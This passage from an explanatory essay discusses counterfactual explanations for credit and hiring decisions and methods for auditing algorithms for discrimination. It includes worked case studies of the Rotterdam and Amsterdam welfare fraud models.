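The lender and the applicant also have opposing interests once the applicant wants to contest the decision. Applicant (1,0,0), for example, would have got the loan with either low debt or a northern postcode. The lender can tell him about the debt and not mention the postcode. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection "explanation hacking". They propose giving the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made.

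Huang and Grote argue that this isn't enough, because a factor can be decisive without being the main reason. Suppose a lender's model takes 2 points off every woman's score, and one woman scores 59 when the pass mark is 60. She lost 10 points for each of four other fields, so a letter listing the four largest reasons wouldn't mention her sex. But she would have got the loan if she had been a man. A correctly ranked list of reasons can therefore omit the fact that matters most to her complaint.

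Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. For example, a Black woman who was refused an interview might still have been refused if she had been a white woman or a Black man, but not if she had been a white man. There are three such alternatives to check with two yes/no characteristics, and 31 with five.

Even the right counterfactual may be only part of a discrimination case. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whose applications for low-skill service jobs were rejected because of personality tests. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his illness explained the result and didn't affect his work. He had job reports to support his claim that it didn't affect his work, but another applicant with the same test result and the same counterfactual explanation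 might not.

A model that is generally accurate can also be wrong about one person. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that his risk would not be high if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual reason doesn't apply to him. The explanation helps him contest the prediction only if he knows enough about his illness to see this.

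Simple data errors are easier to fix without a counterfactual. If a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, a counterfactual reveals the mistake only if it includes that ratio. Showing the applicant the recorded data would be simpler and more reliable. A list of principal reasons helps because the applicant can see which record to check. It would help much more if the letter also included the recorded value, but the US commentary doesn't require that.

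### Letting applicants ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose and test several counterfactuals themselves. Applicant (1,0,0) could ask what would have happened if he had lived in the north, and the lender couldn't choose the question for him. Behm could have asked about both his test result and his race. Since many people wouldn't know what to ask, Huang and Grote also suggest providing case workers who understand the model and the law. This idea comes from Kate Vredenburgh's defence of the right to explanation.

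If people could ask unlimited questions, the answers could reveal the lender's model or private information about other people. The loan model is an extreme example, because an applicant who knows her own result needs only seven more answers to learn every decision it can make. Huang and Grote therefore accept that questions would have to be limited, although this makes people less likely to find the evidence they need. They also concede that people who understand a model can manipulate their data to get a better result, and that privileged people are better placed to do this.

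Some philosophers think the right to explanation achieves too little to justify the burden it imposes. They argue that it holds algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers, and that most people lack the statistical knowledge to use the explanations. Grote and Norbert Paulo have argued for a system closer to the regulation of medicine, in which independent institutions check whether a model is safe. Huang and Grote reply that relying only on such checks would leave individuals with no power over decisions about them.

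Independent checks and individual reviews can be used together. An independent institution can examine thousands of decisions and find a pattern that no applicant could see. But a model that passes such a check can still be wrong about one person, and that person may be the only one who knows why. The European right to request a review lets them present this information. Huang and Grote's proposal would give them more information to present, but it is a philosophical argument, not a system tested on real applicants.

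The answer to a well-chosen question must also matter legally. If the lender using the loan model confirms that applicant (1,0,0) would have got the loan in the north, the applicant has strong evidence that the lender used his postcode. Under the old Regulation B, he could have combined this with data on the two groups' approval rates to argue that the practice had an unjustified effect. He would also need evidence of discriminatory intent in the lender's use of postcode under the current text.

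## What should a discrimination audit use besides attributions?

An auditor should begin with the lender's decisions and use attributions only in the middle of the audit, to choose which fields to test. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Data and access it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State the legal or ethical question | the law, and a description of what the system decides | harms that the question leaves out |
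| Measure outcomes and errors by group | decisions and each person's group; for errors, also the correct answers | the cause of a gap, and gaps that affect small groups |
| Run swap tests | the ability to score altered applications | the effects of any proxies that stay the same |
| Compute attributions | many scores for each case, or the model file | effects that cancel out or are spread over many fields |
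| Change or remove the suspect fields | records with groups, and the ability to rerun the model; training data to retrain it | other fields that can take over |
| Compare alternative models | training data, outcomes and the training procedure | changes after the model goes into use |

### The question and the measure

The evidence an auditor needs most depends on the legal question. Swap tests matter most for disparate treatment, and approval rates for disparate impact. If the question is intent, as it now is for neutral factors under the main US credit regulation, the auditor mostly needs documents.

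Some laws require only the second step. Barach notes that New York City requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools that reports selection rates and impact ratios. An employer with a bad result learns that a gap exists, but not which decisions or factors produced it.

Error rates require more data than approval rates. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can check its approvals but not its refusals. Recorded outcomes can also be biased. If investigators have mostly looked for fraud in one neighbourhood, that neighbourhood will have more recorded fraud.

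### Small groups

The four-fifths rule, a common US rule of thumb, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) objects that a fixed threshold treats a group of 10 people the same as a group of 10,000, and instead tests whether a gap is larger than chance would easily produce.

For large groups, a formula gives the margin of error for the difference in approval rates. If there are fewer than 30 approvals or refusals either inside or outside the group, a simulation replaces the formula. It draws many pairs of approval rates that are plausible given the data and calculates the difference within each pair. The audit reports a violation only if the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero.

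In a group of 10 people, the test detects a disadvantage only if the group's refusal rate is far above the overall rate. If the model refuses 30% of all applicants, it must refuse at least 6 of the 10. If it refuses 50%, it must refuse at least 9. If it refuses 90%, even 10 refusals out of 10 are not enough evidence, because this would happen by chance 35% of the time. The group then needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, which would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵).

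Small samples are a serious problem for employers who interview few applicants, and for audits of combined characteristics such as race, sex and age. Five yes/no characteristics define 32 groups, many of them tiny. Testing all 32 at the usual 5% level would also produce one or two false alarms on average, even if the model had no real gaps. When a group is too small, the auditor should report that there is too little data to tell whether the model discriminates, rather than report no discrimination. Swap tests are especially useful for small groups because the auditor can run them on as many applications as needed.

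### How swap tests fail

A swap test takes only two model runs per decision, but it can leave other signals of the protected trait in place. For example, the hiring model deducts 20 points if a CV contains "she", "women's" or both. If the auditor changes "she" to "he" but leaves "women's chess club", the score stays at 50 and the test misses the penalty. Changing both words raises the score to 70. A real CV may also reveal gender through a college, a sport or a career break, and Barach points out that the test misses proxies that aren't on the auditor's list.

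The altered person may also be unrealistic. A CV from "James", captain of the women's rugby team, is unlike almost anything in the training data, so the odd combination itself may change the score. Changing the team as well makes the CV more believable, but then the auditor can't tell whether the name or the team changed the score. It is best to run both versions and report them separately.

Even a perfect swap test doesn't measure the whole gap between groups. When Barach corrected the decisions that the swap test flagged, the impact ratio rose substantially but still fell short of legal parity. The fields that Barach classed as merit, such as education and working hours, also carried information about group membership.

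### Comparing the attributions of whole groups

An auditor can get more from attributions than a list of suspect fields by comparing their whole distribution between groups. The Equal Treatment Inspector, a classifier that predicts people's group from their Shapley values, makes this comparison. *Beyond Demographic Parity* proposed it in 2023, and Ferrara includes it in a June 2026 thesis. The auditor trains the inspector on one set of people, leaving out the Shapley value of the protected field, and tests it on another.

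The result is an AUC, the chance that the inspector ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the inspector separates the groups no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

This test is stricter than a comparison of approval rates. Each person's Shapley values add up to the score minus a constant, so if the values have the same distribution in both groups, the scores must too. But the values can differ between groups even when the scores don't. Suppose an employer gives one point for a degree and one for five years' experience, and interviews anyone with a point. Everyone in group A has only the degree, and everyone in an equally large group B has only the experience. They all get interviews, so the impact ratio is 1. The Shapley value of the degree is still +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the inspector identifies everyone's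 group correctly.

Ferrara takes any result better than chance as proof that the model treats the groups differently. That seems too strong, because this employer applies one rule to everybody and values both qualifications equally. Popoola and Sheppard propose a more reasonable condition: comparing explanations only among people who are alike on the features relevant to the task. A moving company's model would pass if men and women who can lift the same weight had the same distribution of attributions.

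Using the inspector does have an advantage over looking for group differences in the data. *Beyond Demographic Parity* describes an experiment with 10,000 simulated people and one feature correlated with group. An inspector trained on the raw features flagged the model even when it did not use that feature, while the inspector trained on Shapley values flagged the model only when it did. On US income data, education was a strong source of differences between racial groups, and working hours mattered less.

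An AUC of 0.5 shows only that this inspector failed to find a difference. The experiments used logistic regression, which can miss differences in how inputs combine. In the earlier example, members of group A have both qualifications or neither, and members of group B have exactly one. A logistic regression gets an AUC of 0.5 there, although a decision tree could identify everyone's group.

### From suspect fields to better models

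When attributions point to a field, the auditor can test whether that field contributes to the gap between groups by using quantitative input influence and changing related fields together. The auditor can also retrain the model without the field to see whether other fields take its place, as they often do. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) removed the protected attributes from a Taiwanese credit dataset and applied standard fairness corrections, but found that signals of gender remained in the other fields.

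Searching for a model with a smaller gap between groups is often more effective than deleting suspect features, as FinRegLab found for lenders. But if a developer trains 100 models and picks the one with the smallest gap, part of its advantage is probably luck, so the auditor should measure the gap again on new applicants. The auditor should also compare the model with the human process it would replace, which may be biased too.

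### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. It selected about 1,000 people a year on average. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an audit of the model in 2023. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the tests.

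The model consisted of 500 boosted trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The reporters obtained the code, a list of inputs ranked by importance, and the model file after nearly two years of requests and negotiations. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included rows of it in a file of charts.

The reporters first compared how often people in different groups fell into the riskiest 10%. They then ran swap tests on copies of the whole dataset, such as one where everyone was a man and another where everyone was a woman.

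The results for parents and women show why an audit needs both the comparison of groups and the swap test. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data. When the reporters changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics of parents. Women's average risk score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone produced a difference of almost 0.02, because women's other characteristics had offset part of the penalty. In the swap test, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men.

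About 20 of the model's inputs concerned language. All else being equal, people who hadn't passed the Dutch language requirement were over 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as people who had passed it 720 days earlier. When the reporters changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, the ratio between poor and strong speakers was 2.22. A ranking of individual inputs would split this effect across many rows. The model had no field for ethnicity, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language indirect discrimination by origin.

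Combinations of inputs had even larger effects. The model flagged a profile of a migrant mother more than five times as often as the opposite profile, a single Dutch man. The reporters chose these profiles based partly on interviews with people who had been investigated, since nobody could test every combination of 315 inputs.

The audit had important gaps. The reporters couldn't compare error rates because they didn't know which people in the data had committed fraud. Some of their altered records described unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child. They repeated the tests on synthetic records and mostly got similar results, but swapping fields in those records can also produce unlikely people.

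Some of the strongest evidence came from the training data. Age was by far the most important input in the city's own ranking, and being young raised the score. The data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. An importance score could show that the model relied heavily on age, but not how few young people were in the training data.

Rotterdam had stopped using the model before the reporters got access to it. According to the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, the city paused it in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results. The city's code included a script for comparing how often the model flagged different groups, but the city confirmed that it hadn't used the script.

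### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and used just 15 features, leaving out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

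The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and had experts check the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
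| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures, the model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants, and on the last, against Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation. When these rates differ, narrowing the gap on one measure generally widens the gap on another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

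By that measure, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city retrained the model, giving less weight to past applications from non-Western applicants that had merited investigation and more weight to those that had not. This nearly eliminated the gap. But the gap in the last measure grew, and so did a gap between parents and other applicants that the city had not tried to correct.

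In 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model had learned from an unusual population. Chance may also have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of 800 male applicants and 24.4% of 800 female applicants, for example, the gap of 4.4 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

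The process was still biased after the city cancelled the model. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, and its own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Some critics had objections to the project that no test could settle. A council representing welfare recipients argued that using an algorithm to look for fraud was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

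### Are interpretable models easier to audit?

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalised additive model that uses boosted trees to build the curve for each feature. Anyone with the model can read what each feature contributed to a score. This avoids the sampling errors that can arise when explaining a complex model afterwards, and any doubt about whether the explanation matches the calculation. It also makes the inputs easier to discuss with people outside the project. After the welfare recipients' council objected, the city dropped age and reduced the number of features.

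But inspecting the model could not have revealed the biases that ended the project, because gender and nationality weren't inputs. Neither had a curve to inspect, and a swap test on those fields would have found no effect for anyone. The city found the bias only by counting the wrongly flagged people in each group. During the pilot, the gaps between groups changed because the applicants were different, even though the reweighted model was the same as before.

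Smart Check's failure isn't evidence that a more complex model would have been fairer. If two models are about equally accurate, the interpretable one is the better choice, because the auditor can see immediately which fields to test, without estimating attributions. The rest of the audit is just as necessary for an interpretable model.

### Access for auditors

An organisation that controls a model can make its explanations look innocuous, so an auditor needs independent evidence, such as decision letters collected from applicants or test applications that the auditor writes. Official descriptions are not enough. The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register has an entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, in which Amsterdam still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry lists the model as out of use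 but doesn't mention the results of the pilot.

Privacy law can prevent an organisation from sharing the records an auditor needs. Amsterdam gave the reporters its code and several versions of the model, but it could not give them applicants' data. So the reporters designed tests for the city to run, and the city returned only the totals for eight demographic characteristics, before and after reweighting. Lighthouse Reports suggests this could be a template for other audits.

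The arrangement requires trust, because the city could have sent false numbers. The reporters saw no sign that it had, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. But the city couldn't reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases, and some figures differed from its published bias report by more than rounding. An auditor could ask the organisation to include some invented records in the test. If the auditor has a copy of the model and knows what it should output for those records, they can use the returned totals to check whether the organisation ran the test correctly.
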